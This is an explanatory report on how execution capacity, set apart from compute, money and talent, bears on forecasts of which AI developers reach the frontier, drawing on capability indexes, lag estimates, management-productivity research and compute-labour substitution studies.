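# Execution capacity in forecasts of who will reach the AI frontier

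## What the AI frontier is and who has reached it

Execution capacity is how much working technology an organization produces from a given amount of money, computing power and skilled labor, and how fast. It matters for forecasting which companies and states will build the most capable AI systems, because such forecasts usually start from things that are easy to count, such as chips, budgets and researchers. Some organizations with plenty of all of these have failed to catch up in complex technologies, and some with much less have caught up.

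The AI frontier is the level of the most capable models available at a given date. In early December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are at the frontier. Several of the richest companies in the world and a group of Chinese developers are behind them.

### Making a frontier model

Today's leading models are neural networks whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers in two main stages.

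In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of a word in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct fragment a little more probable. After trillions of such predictions, the developer has a base model with broad knowledge and skills that does not reliably carry tasks through. Much of that reliability comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a fault in a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model of that name to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend.

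More reinforcement learning may not make up for a weak base model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares two of the company's models at several levels of reasoning effort. It looks at how their scores on the kinds of task Meta targeted after pretraining relate to their scores on tasks it did not target. Muse Wonder Full, which has the larger base model, did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for the older Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. Meta attributes the difference to the stronger base. Two models from one company are weak evidence, and they may have differed in more than their base models. Still, if Meta is right, a challenger has to pay for serious pretraining and cannot rely on skillful post-training instead.

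Both stages need compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model of April 2026, took about 10^25 of them. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a data center that draws power on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

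Pretraining needs large amounts of text, while reinforcement learning needs tasks with reliable graders, which people have to build. Staff choose the data, design the network, run small experiments before a big training run, and diagnose problems during it. People who can do this are expensive. Sequoia Capital's 2025 essay *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* describes pay packages in the tens and hundreds of millions of dollars and argues that large clusters of chips are no longer enough. Sequoia invests in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in the idea that talent can beat scale. Money pays for all the other inputs, but a company can buy chips far more easily than it can assemble a team that knows how to use them.

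### Lag, catch-up programs and the six-month line

A follower's lag is the number of months it takes to reach a capability level after the leader has reached it. A catch-up program is a funded attempt by a company or state to reach a frontier that others have already reached. Meta is running one. It began rebuilding its AI work from the ground up fourteen months before it released Muse Wonder in October 2026.

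This report counts a developer as having reached the frontier when its best model is no more than six months behind the leading model. The six-month threshold is a working choice not based on any standard, though the history of the lead gives it some support. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A three-month threshold would therefore depend largely on when developers happened to release their models, while a twelve-month threshold would include almost every serious developer.

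### How a capability index works

No single test covers everything a model can do, and good models soon score near the maximum on any one test. Forecasters therefore rely on indexes that combine many tests. The two best-known indexes work quite differently.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scores models by a weighted average of test results. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index has nine tests in four groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), and each group counts for a quarter of the total. One coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, counts for 15%. It consists of 132 changes to real open-source software, scored on whether a project's maintainer would accept the result. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, scored 46%, which adds 0.15 × 46 = 6.9 points to its overall score. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, which rises with wins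 and falls with losses, as in chess. To include this rating in the average, the firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The best rating when version 5 launched, 1,812, becomes 0.656 and adds 9.8 points out of a possible 15.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, draws on 41 benchmarks, and most models have taken only some of them. Epoch AI gets round this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, from the cases where several models took the same tests. In simplified form:

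expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software task a model could complete.

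The ECI is better for measuring lags because it puts models from different years on one scale. Meta's Muse Spark, released on April 8, 2026, scored 154.6 in Epoch AI's table. The first model in the table to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released on December 11, 2025, which scored 154.7, so Meta's lag was about four months. Calculated the same way, the lag was five months for Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, six for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, seven for GLM-5.2 from China's Z.ai, and just over eight for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.3 Beta from xAI, now SpaceX's AI division. All six lagging models came out between April and June 2026.

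These lags are uncertain. Epoch's uncertainty range for Grok 4.3 Beta runs from 146.2 to 155.3. The lag would be a year at the bottom of that range and between two and three months at the top.

Scores from different versions of an index cannot be compared, because the tests change between versions. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 59. On version 4.3, introduced a few months later, the same two models scored 50 and 47. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5.

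Gaps between models also change with the version of the index. The best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). This may be because 60% of version 5 relies on private questions or held-out answers, which developers cannot train for directly. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune harder for public benchmarks, so older indexes may have overstated how capable these models were. But version 5 also added new kinds of work, such as scientific research tasks, and the wider gap may partly reflect real weakness there.

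### The standing in early December 2026

The table gives the best available version 5 score for each developer that has one. Claude Fable 5.2's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and Google's comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That article also puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, at about 62. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, recorded the score for Large 4, made by the French company Mistral. Muse Wonder's score comes from another Artificial Analysis article, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026). That score does not cover the stronger Muse Wonder Full.

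| Developer | Model | Score, version 5 | Date of score (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | November 17 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | November 17 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | October 27 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | November |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | October 27 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 | October 27 |
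| Mistral | Large 4 | 26 | November 2 |

Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) places slightly above Carbon. Anthropic still leads OpenAI in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*.

SpaceX, Alibaba, Amazon and Apple are harder to place because they have no published version 5 total. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July, when the leader had 60. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 40 on version 4.3, against 53 for the leaders. In the October results, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic and OpenAI models in the first five places and a Google model next at 50, so any model from these four companies that it had tested by then scored 50 or less.

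Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are clearly within the six-month limit. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the index, where the top score three weeks earlier was 58. Meta and Moonshot are harder to place because version 5 is too new to show when the leaders first passed 44 or 46. Both were within the limit on older versions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, when Claude Fable 5, then about five weeks old, had 60. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on version 4.3, where Claude Fable 5 had 50. If no earlier model had passed 48, Meta was less than five months behind on that version. Both companies now trail by about 20 points on a harder set of tests, but it is uncertain whether that gap amounts to more than six months. DeepSeek and Z.ai were already outside the limit in the spring, according to Epoch's figures, and their best released models now score below Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model.

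The field looks much closer in rankings based on people's preferences. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic stood at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494, OpenAI at 1,481, Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. By the usual Elo formula, the 79-point gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek means that voters would pick DeepSeek's answer about 39% of the time. The harder tests are a better guide for forecasts of who will build the most capable systems, because many everyday questions do not separate a very good model from a good one.

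### Spending and capability do not line up

Resources alone don't determine who has the best models. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Meta has spent heavily on researchers and computing, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, calls the results "true frontier models". Meta's Muse Wonder Full came first on one test of reasoning over long professional documents, but overall Muse Wonder scores two points below a model from Moonshot, a start-up.

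Companies seldom publish what a model cost, so the clearest comparison uses estimated training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, released a month later. Grok 4 used between seven and eight times as much compute but scored lower, 147.1 against 150.0. Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so this does not prove that OpenAI had the better model. But such a large compute advantage should have produced a visible lead, and it did not. Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 148.4 with little more than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated compute, though it benefited from what the field had learned in between.

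One explanation is that the laggards are short of some input. A rich company can still lack chips that arrive on time, good training tasks, or the few people who have trained a frontier model before. In that case, a more careful count of inputs would have been enough to predict the result.

Another explanation is weak execution, meaning that the organization has the inputs but gets less out of them than its rivals do. This is the explanation that would justify treating execution capacity as a separate factor in a forecast. It is also the easiest to abuse, because people can cite any disappointing model as evidence for it after the fact.

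A company may also rank low because it isn't trying to reach the frontier. Building frontier models is very expensive, and a firm that mainly wants AI in its products can train small, cheap models or back another lab. In 2025, Sequoia Capital counted Amazon and Anthropic as a single contender. A low rank is little evidence of what such a company could do, and a forecaster who treats it as a sign of inability will underestimate the company if it later decides to compete.

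## What execution capacity means and how to measure it

Execution capacity depends on four abilities: choosing what to build, making the parts work together, learning from failure, and stopping or redirecting work. These abilities overlap, and most studies measure a mixture of them, but a lab can be good at one and bad at another.

Choosing what to build matters a great deal, because good work on the wrong model is mostly wasted. A lab decides how large a model to train, on what data and for which uses, months before it can see whether it chose well. The parts then have to work together. Training software, chips, data and graders may each pass their own tests and still fail in combination, for example when one team's grader rewards a habit that another team is trying to train out of the model.

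Learning from failure takes more than keeping records. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes Indian weaving mills that the researchers set out to improve. At the start, 93% of the mills recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard system for analyzing the records and acting on them.

Stopping or redirecting work means taking people and chips off a failing project early enough for them to be useful elsewhere. A program that can't do this may look healthy from outside for years because it keeps spending and hiring.

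### How it differs from talent, money and luck

Execution capacity differs from talent, which leaves a lab when its people do. Suppose ten engineers move to another lab and do worse there with the same compute. Something at the old lab was raising their output, perhaps its tools or colleagues who caught their mistakes, and it is part of that lab's execution capacity.

Money can keep an organization going without making it productive. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, found that state-owned plants in China earned 41% less revenue from the same amount of labor and capital than private domestic plants did, as if subsidies were keeping unprofitable plants open.

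Luck is harder to rule out. Two labs may choose different training methods for equally good reasons, and only one of the methods works. The lab that chose it will look better managed, but it has no advantage the next time it has to choose.

Absorptive capacity is an organization's ability to understand and use outside knowledge, and it depends on what the organization already knows. A lab whose researchers can reproduce a rival's published method within weeks has high absorptive capacity, but its execution is weak if it then needs a year to get that method into a released model.

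A state's general administrative capacity is its ability to collect taxes, enforce laws and run public services. A government can do all of this well and still run a bad chip program. Management can vary widely even within one company. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) used a US Census Bureau survey of about 35,000 factories and found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. States are not firms, but this is some reason to judge a program on its own record rather than on its government's reputation.

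### The production function and its residual

Economists usually measure this kind of ability with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. A common form is

Y = A × K^a × L^b

Y is output, K is capital (for an AI lab, mostly compute) and L is labor. The exponents a and b set how strongly output responds to capital and labor. If a is 0.5, 1% more compute raises output by about 0.5%. A multiplies the result, so a lab with twice the A of another produces twice as much from the same compute and staff.

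Nobody can observe A directly, so economists measure the other terms and divide: A = Y / (K^a × L^b). A is therefore a residual, the part of a difference in output that measured inputs do not explain. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010), a review of research on why businesses differ in productivity, calls it "in some ways a measure of our ignorance".

Alder and Birch are two invented labs. In this example, a lab's output is the number of improvements it gets into its released models in a year. Both exponents are 0.5, which means taking square roots.

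| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in thousands (K) | 100 | 400 |
| Researchers (L) | 400 | 900 |
| Combined inputs (√K × √L) | 10 × 20 = 200 | 20 × 30 = 600 |
| Improvements released (Y) | 200 | 300 |
| A = Y / combined inputs | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Birch releases one and a half times as many improvements as Alder, but with three times the combined inputs. With Alder's A, it would have released 600. The choice of exponents matters little here because Birch has more of both inputs. Birch's A is 45% of Alder's with a at 0.7 and b at 0.3, and 56% with the exponents swapped.

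Errors in the inputs can matter much more. Suppose most of Birch's chips arrived late, so that it had only 100,000 working on average over the year. Its combined inputs are 10 × 30 = 300, its A is 1.0, and the difference between the labs is gone. Whether Birch executed badly still depends on why the chips were late. If the supplier failed to deliver, Birch was short of an input. If the chips sat in a warehouse because Birch could not get its data center running, the delay was a failure of execution, and counting only working chips hides it.

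Output is also difficult to measure. Capability indexes such as Epoch AI's can't be used directly as Y because their zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130. Economists often take the exponents from each input's share of costs, or estimate them statistically from data on many producers. Syverson describes a long-standing problem with the statistical estimates. Efficient producers tend to use more inputs, so a careless estimate attributes some of A's effect to the inputs. The same is likely in AI, where a lab with a good record finds it easier to raise money for chips. Estimates for AI labs are even rougher because few labs publish what inputs they use.

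### How large the gaps are in manufacturing

Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, according to Syverson, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Before any adjustment for inputs the gap is much wider. Bloom and Van Reenen, in *Why do management practices differ across firms and countries?*, cite a fourfold gap in output per employee from the same research, and attribute only half of it to inputs such as capital. (The halving works on a logarithmic scale, on which a fourfold gap is two doublings and a gap of 1.92 is about one.)

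Adjusting for measured differences between workers leaves most of the productivity gap between firms unexplained. Syverson describes a Danish study that adjusted for workers' education, experience, gender and time in the industry. The ratio of productivity at the 90th percentile to productivity at the 10th fell only from 3.74 to 3.36. Years of schooling are a crude measure of talent, though, and would not identify the few people who have trained a frontier model before.

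Hsieh and Klenow measured revenue productivity, the revenue a plant gets from given labor and capital, in India, China and the United States. Their data covered around 40,000 Indian plants a year, between 100,000 and 200,000 Chinese firms and over 160,000 American plants. Revenue productivity at the 90th percentile was 5.0 times that at the 10th in India, 4.9 times in China and 3.3 times in the United States.

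In Hsieh and Klenow's model, these gaps measure how badly an economy distributes labor and capital among its plants, not how well people run them. An efficient plant in an undistorted market expands and lowers its price until it earns no more from its inputs than its competitors do. A plant that still earns much more must face some barrier to growing, and one that earns much less probably has a subsidy. Hsieh and Klenow calculated that distributing labor and capital as well as the United States does would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India.

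Part of the measured gain from reallocating inputs is an artifact of bad data. *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (Bils, Klenow and Ruane, 2021) corrects for measurement error and finds that the potential gains fall by 20% in India and by 60% in the United States. The remaining gains in India are still large. A forecast based on a country's total stock of chips or engineers can therefore overstate what the country will produce, because many of them may be in the wrong organizations, even if every organization is well run.

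### The circularity objection

If execution capacity is defined as a residual, it can account for any result, so no outcome would count against the theory. When a lab with a very large cluster releases a poor model, an observer can say that its execution was weak, and if the next model is good, that its execution improved. Saying that Birch released less than it should have because its A was low only restates the table.

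The objection is correct when an observer calculates A from the same result he wants to explain. It is weaker when A comes from an earlier period. Syverson reports that when economists predict a producer's productivity from its productivity the year before, the coefficient is about 0.6 to 0.8. If productivity gaps between producers shrink at that rate every year, between a fifth and a half of today's gap will remain after three years. If the gap were due only to luck, we would expect none of it to remain. But a gap due to hidden inputs would also last, since a plant with unusually good machines this year will probably have them next year.

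A better reply is to measure the organization separately from its output, and then see whether the measurement predicts the output.

### Management surveys and an experiment

Bloom and van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, measured management practices at 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked open questions about 18 practices, such as how the firm promoted people. They scored the answers without telling the managers, and the firms were small enough that the interviewers probably didn't know how well each firm was performing. Different interviewers called more than 60 of the firms a second time, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.73.

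Firms with higher management scores had higher productivity and profits and were more likely to survive. Syverson reports that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management scores corresponded to 3.2–7.5% higher productivity, which is 10–23% of the gap between firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity. Management scores therefore account for a useful share of the residual but leave most of it unexplained.

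The Census Bureau survey gives a similar share on a much larger scale. Plants had to respond by law, and 16 questions covered how they monitored production, set targets and rewarded or dismissed people. Differences in these management practices accounted for about 22% of the productivity gap between plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles, about as much as research spending and almost twice as much as information technology. Technology, workers' skills and management together accounted for about 44%. More than half of the gap was unexplained, so attributing all of it to "management" or "execution" would be a guess.

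The share may be somewhat higher for differences between countries. *Management as a Technology* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) puts it at about 30%.

Surveys alone can't show whether better management makes firms successful, because successful firms may simply be able to afford better management. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 17 family-owned textile firms near Mumbai, India, with 28 plants between them, to two groups. Consultants spent a month examining plants in both groups and recommended changes from a list of 38 standard practices, such as preventive maintenance and systematic records of defects. Only the plants in the treatment group got four more months of help carrying out the recommendations.

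Use of the 38 practices rose by 38 percentage points in the treatment plants and by 12 points in the control plants, which had received the advice alone. Output rose by 9.4% and productivity by 16.6% relative to the control firms. Quality defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials. Because the help was assigned at random, better firms couldn't have selected themselves into it, so the improvement is good evidence that better management raises productivity.

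When the team returned in 2017, some of the improvement had been lost. The treatment plants had gone from using 25% of the practices to 60%, then fallen to 46%. The control plants had gone from 28% to 40%, then fallen to 32%. The researchers still estimated that output per worker was about 35% higher in the treatment firms than in the control group. They inferred this from the number of looms per employee, because they lacked the budget to collect full production data again. The practices had spread to other plants of the same firms but hardly at all between firms in the study.

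Seventeen firms is a small sample, and the mills were badly run to begin with. Before the results were available, Syverson asked whether a trial in India might show the largest gains that better management could produce anywhere. A well-run company would probably gain less from the same consultants.

### From factories to research

None of the productivity figures above should be used directly in a forecast about AI labs, because labs get feedback on their work much less often than weaving mills do. A mill makes the same kind of product every day and can count its defects by the evening, while a research lab may make a few large bets in a year and wait months for the results.

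Some evidence suggests that management matters outside factories. PEDL (2017), a research program on businesses in poor countries, describes how researchers have extended the interview survey to shops, hospitals and schools. In the Census survey, plants with more structured management also innovated more, but a factory is very different from an organization whose only product is research.

Drug discovery is a closer comparison. *Measuring Competence?* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1994) used internal records of individual research programs at ten large pharmaceutical companies. It separated competence in particular fields from "architectural" competence, roughly the ability to combine such knowledge across the organization. Together, these seemed to explain a significant part of the differences in research productivity between companies. Furman (2003) summarizes several studies of the 1980s and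 1990s in which companies organized to promote in-house basic science were more productive at discovering drugs.

Another Henderson and Cockburn paper, *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, traced much of the apparent difference between companies to the mix of projects in their portfolios, which changes slowly. This weakens the case that some companies are better organized in general, because a company may have done well by being in fields where discoveries came more easily. But managers chose those fields, or at least chose to stay in them, and choosing what to build is one of the four abilities. How much credit they deserve depends on whether they could have known at the time that discoveries would come more easily there.

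The most serious evidence on the other side comes from patents. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) examined 37 years of American patents, covering more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies. It estimated that inventors' own human capital was 5 to 10 times as important as their firms' capabilities in explaining differences in inventors' output. If AI research works the same way, a forecaster should mostly follow where the best researchers go.

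This result is about differences between individuals, but a forecast about labs is about differences between large groups. Suppose inventors' abilities have a variance of 7 and firms' effects a variance of 1. In groups of 100 inventors picked at random, most of the individual differences cancel out, and the variance of the group average is 7/100, or 0.07. The firm's effect is the same for all 100 inventors, so its variance stays at 1. Firms would therefore explain far more of the difference between groups than individual ability would.

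Labs do not pick researchers at random. If one lab can hire most of the best people, differences in ability will not cancel out between labs, and talent will explain much of that lab's lead. A frontier model also needs many people to work on the same object, whereas a few people can produce a patent. On balance, the patent study is a good reason to count talent carefully as an input, but a weak reason to ignore how a lab uses it.

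Luck also plays a larger part in research than in manufacturing. Syverson cites a study of Spanish firms in which research and development roughly doubled the uncertainty about how a firm's productivity would change. One disappointing model is therefore weaker evidence of poor execution than one bad year at a factory.

### Indicators to record in advance

Forecasters can seldom interview an AI lab's managers, let alone run experiments on them, but they can record facts about a program before its result is known. Each fact has some connection with execution capacity but can also mislead.

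Slipped dates are the easiest evidence of execution capacity to collect. A forecaster should record the first date a developer announced as well as every later one, because companies tend to talk only about the latest. Repeated delays to the same component suggest that the people in charge don't understand the problem, or that bad news reaches them late. A single delay is much weaker evidence, because a supplier may have been late, the developer may have added safety tests, or the first date may have been a boast. A developer with no missed dates may just be secretive and not announce any.

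The return visit to the Indian mills provides the best evidence for watching leadership turnover. In the treatment plants where the consultants had worked, the arrival of a new plant manager accounted for well over half of the practices that plants dropped. In the control plants, which had improved less, new managers made no clear difference. A departure is therefore a worse sign in a program that has been working than in one that has been failing, where a new leader may be the remedy. The size of the effect is uncertain even for chief executives. Syverson describes a study that followed top managers from company to company. A statistical model explained 72% of the variation in returns without the managers' identities and 77% with them.

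Execution capacity can also fall when leaders stay but have less time for the work. Nearly three in ten of the practices that the mills dropped were lost because directors had less time for the plant, often because of other businesses. So it is worth recording when the head of an AI program takes on another large job, although an outsider may not know whether a capable deputy is running the program.

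The time from decision to release is a single measure of all four abilities. Meta took fourteen months from the start of its rebuilding to Muse Wonder, which a forecaster can compare with similar efforts elsewhere. But a developer can do well on this measure by releasing a poor model quickly, so it needs to be paired with a capability score. The starting date is also debatable, since companies often announce a decision long after making it. If a follower is quick because others have already published the difficult steps, its speed mainly reflects absorptive capacity.

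These measures are still open to the circularity objection if the forecaster picks the indicators after the outcome is known. Almost every large program, including those that succeeded, has missed a date or lost an executive. The forecaster therefore has to write down beforehand which signs would count as good or bad, and how much each should change the probability. If programs rated weak then reach the frontier as often as programs rated strong, the ratings have no predictive value, however well they seem to explain each case.

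## How far compute and labour explain an AI lab's progress

To judge how well an AI lab executes, a forecaster first has to know how much progress its compute and researchers should have produced. That depends on how well compute can make up for weak research and on where progress comes from.

### Can compute replace researchers?

AI labs use researchers' work and research compute to develop better training methods. Research compute is the processing power a lab uses for experiments, rather than for training its final models or serving customers. A lab with mediocre researchers and many chips might test every idea, while a lab with better researchers tests only the promising ones. Or the extra chips might add little, because the mediocre researchers have no ideas worth testing.

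Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which of these is closer to the truth. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. They used a more flexible production function than the one in the previous section:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

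F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labor and γ is the weight of compute. The important term is σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to research effort. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the earlier production function, with exponents γ and 1−γ.

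Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what the companies bought. If a company minimises its costs, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. This method avoids having to measure how good each company's algorithms were.

When Whitfill and Wu used raw compute as K, they estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so the two looked like good substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. A cluster ten times as large allows no more full-size tests if training a model also takes ten times as much compute. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate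 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and vice versa.

The two results disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Over the period, labs shifted their spending from wages toward compute. Raw compute was getting much cheaper relative to wages, so by that measure labs were substituting compute for labour. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If labs spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments even as these became relatively more expensive, they probably couldn't do without them.

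Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Research compute is the weakest figure. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate based on it "could be badly wrong". The assumption also puts almost the same series on both sides of the equation, so the close fit of the frontier-experiments version (it accounts for 98% of the variation) is not impressive. On the other hand, if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of frontier models to the equation should not have changed σ, but it changed σ completely.

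Whitfill and Wu also gave each company its own constant, which removes any lasting difference in productivity between companies. The study therefore can't show which lab executes best, but it bears on whether a lab can make up for poor execution by buying more chips.

### What a less effective lab has to pay

The usual compromise is to set σ at 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of this kind from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

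software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose a lab has as many researchers as the leader but makes only half as much progress from the same inputs. Doubling its research compute would multiply its progress by only 2^0.45, or about 1.37. To keep pace, it needs 2^(1/0.45) times the leader's research compute, or about 4.7 times as much.

The result depends heavily on the compute exponent, and also on what "half as effective" means. If only the researchers are half as effective, and the lab runs experiments as well as its rivals, it needs less extra compute to compensate. The compute and labour exponents add up to 1 throughout the table.

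| Compute exponent | Compute needed if the whole lab is half as effective | Compute needed if only its researchers are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10.1 times | 5.0 times |
| 0.45 | 4.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.50 | 4.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.60 | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.70 | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |

The elasticity, σ, can matter even more than the exponents. Suppose the starting point is the leader's current mix of inputs and the weight of compute is still 0.45. If σ is 2.58, the lab that is half as effective needs about 3.6 times the leader's compute. If σ is 0.5, it can never keep pace, because it needs to double its research effort and even unlimited compute would raise that effort by a factor of only 1/0.55, or 1.8. A forecaster who uses the 4.7 figure should therefore leave some probability that no amount of compute would be enough.

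### Compute stocks and the standing of the models

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-supplied developers had at the end of 2025. The unit is the peak processing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip. The scores are the Artificial Analysis version 5 results given earlier.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Best version 5 score, late 2026 |
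|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | 60 |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | about 62 |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 65 |
| Meta's AI lab | part of Meta's 2.3 million | 44 |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | none |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable, because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of each company's compute goes to frontier AI rather than to advertising, recommendations and, at Google, cloud customers.

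Compute separates these five labs from nearly everyone else, but it predicts their order poorly. Anthropic leads with perhaps 60% of OpenAI's compute, which doesn't require a large advantage in execution. With the 0.45 exponent and equal labor, a lab with 1 million chips needs to be 27% more effective to keep pace with one that has 1.7 million. OpenAI's compute has also grown about fourfold a year, so having 1.7 times as much is a head start of less than five months.

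Meta's position is harder to explain by compute. Outside estimates split its chips about equally between frontier AI and recommendations in mid-2025. Half of its 2.3 million chips is a little over 1 million, about the same as Epoch AI's minimum for Anthropic, yet Meta's tested model scores 21 points lower than Anthropic's. Meta may have had more chips left for research, since both totals include chips that serve customers, and Anthropic had far more customer demand to meet. But Meta turned decisively toward frontier AI only in late 2025, so its lab had spent much less time using those chips. Weak execution or a late start could therefore explain the gap.

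These estimates go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire stock nine months earlier. Labs also rent compute from each other, as Anthropic has from xAI.

### How much compute the leader really used

Outsiders' estimates of training compute have also been wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that most of the recent growth in capability came from better algorithms, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

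Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures, so this is only a belief, and one that favours the company. Anthropic also disclosed only that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, could therefore have used more.

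A lab with a small training run may still need a lot of compute. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a million of them running at 40% of that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about three days. The rest of Anthropic's compute must be going to experiments, other training runs and customers. Kaplan's two statements are therefore consistent, and a forecaster should pay more attention to research compute than to the size of the final run.

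Suppose a forecaster believes that the leader's best model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train when it actually took 10^26. He will underestimate the leader's training efficiency by a factor of three. He may dismiss a follower that can use only 10^26, although that was enough for the leader. He will also be surprised when a company with a much larger training run still ends up behind, because he thought the leader's advantage was mostly chips. Grok 4, for example, took at least five times as many operations as most of the Claude models of 2026, on the speculative estimate given earlier.

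If outsiders overestimate every lab by the same factor, their comparisons between labs are still correct. They can't check whether the factor is the same, because the other labs keep their figures secret.

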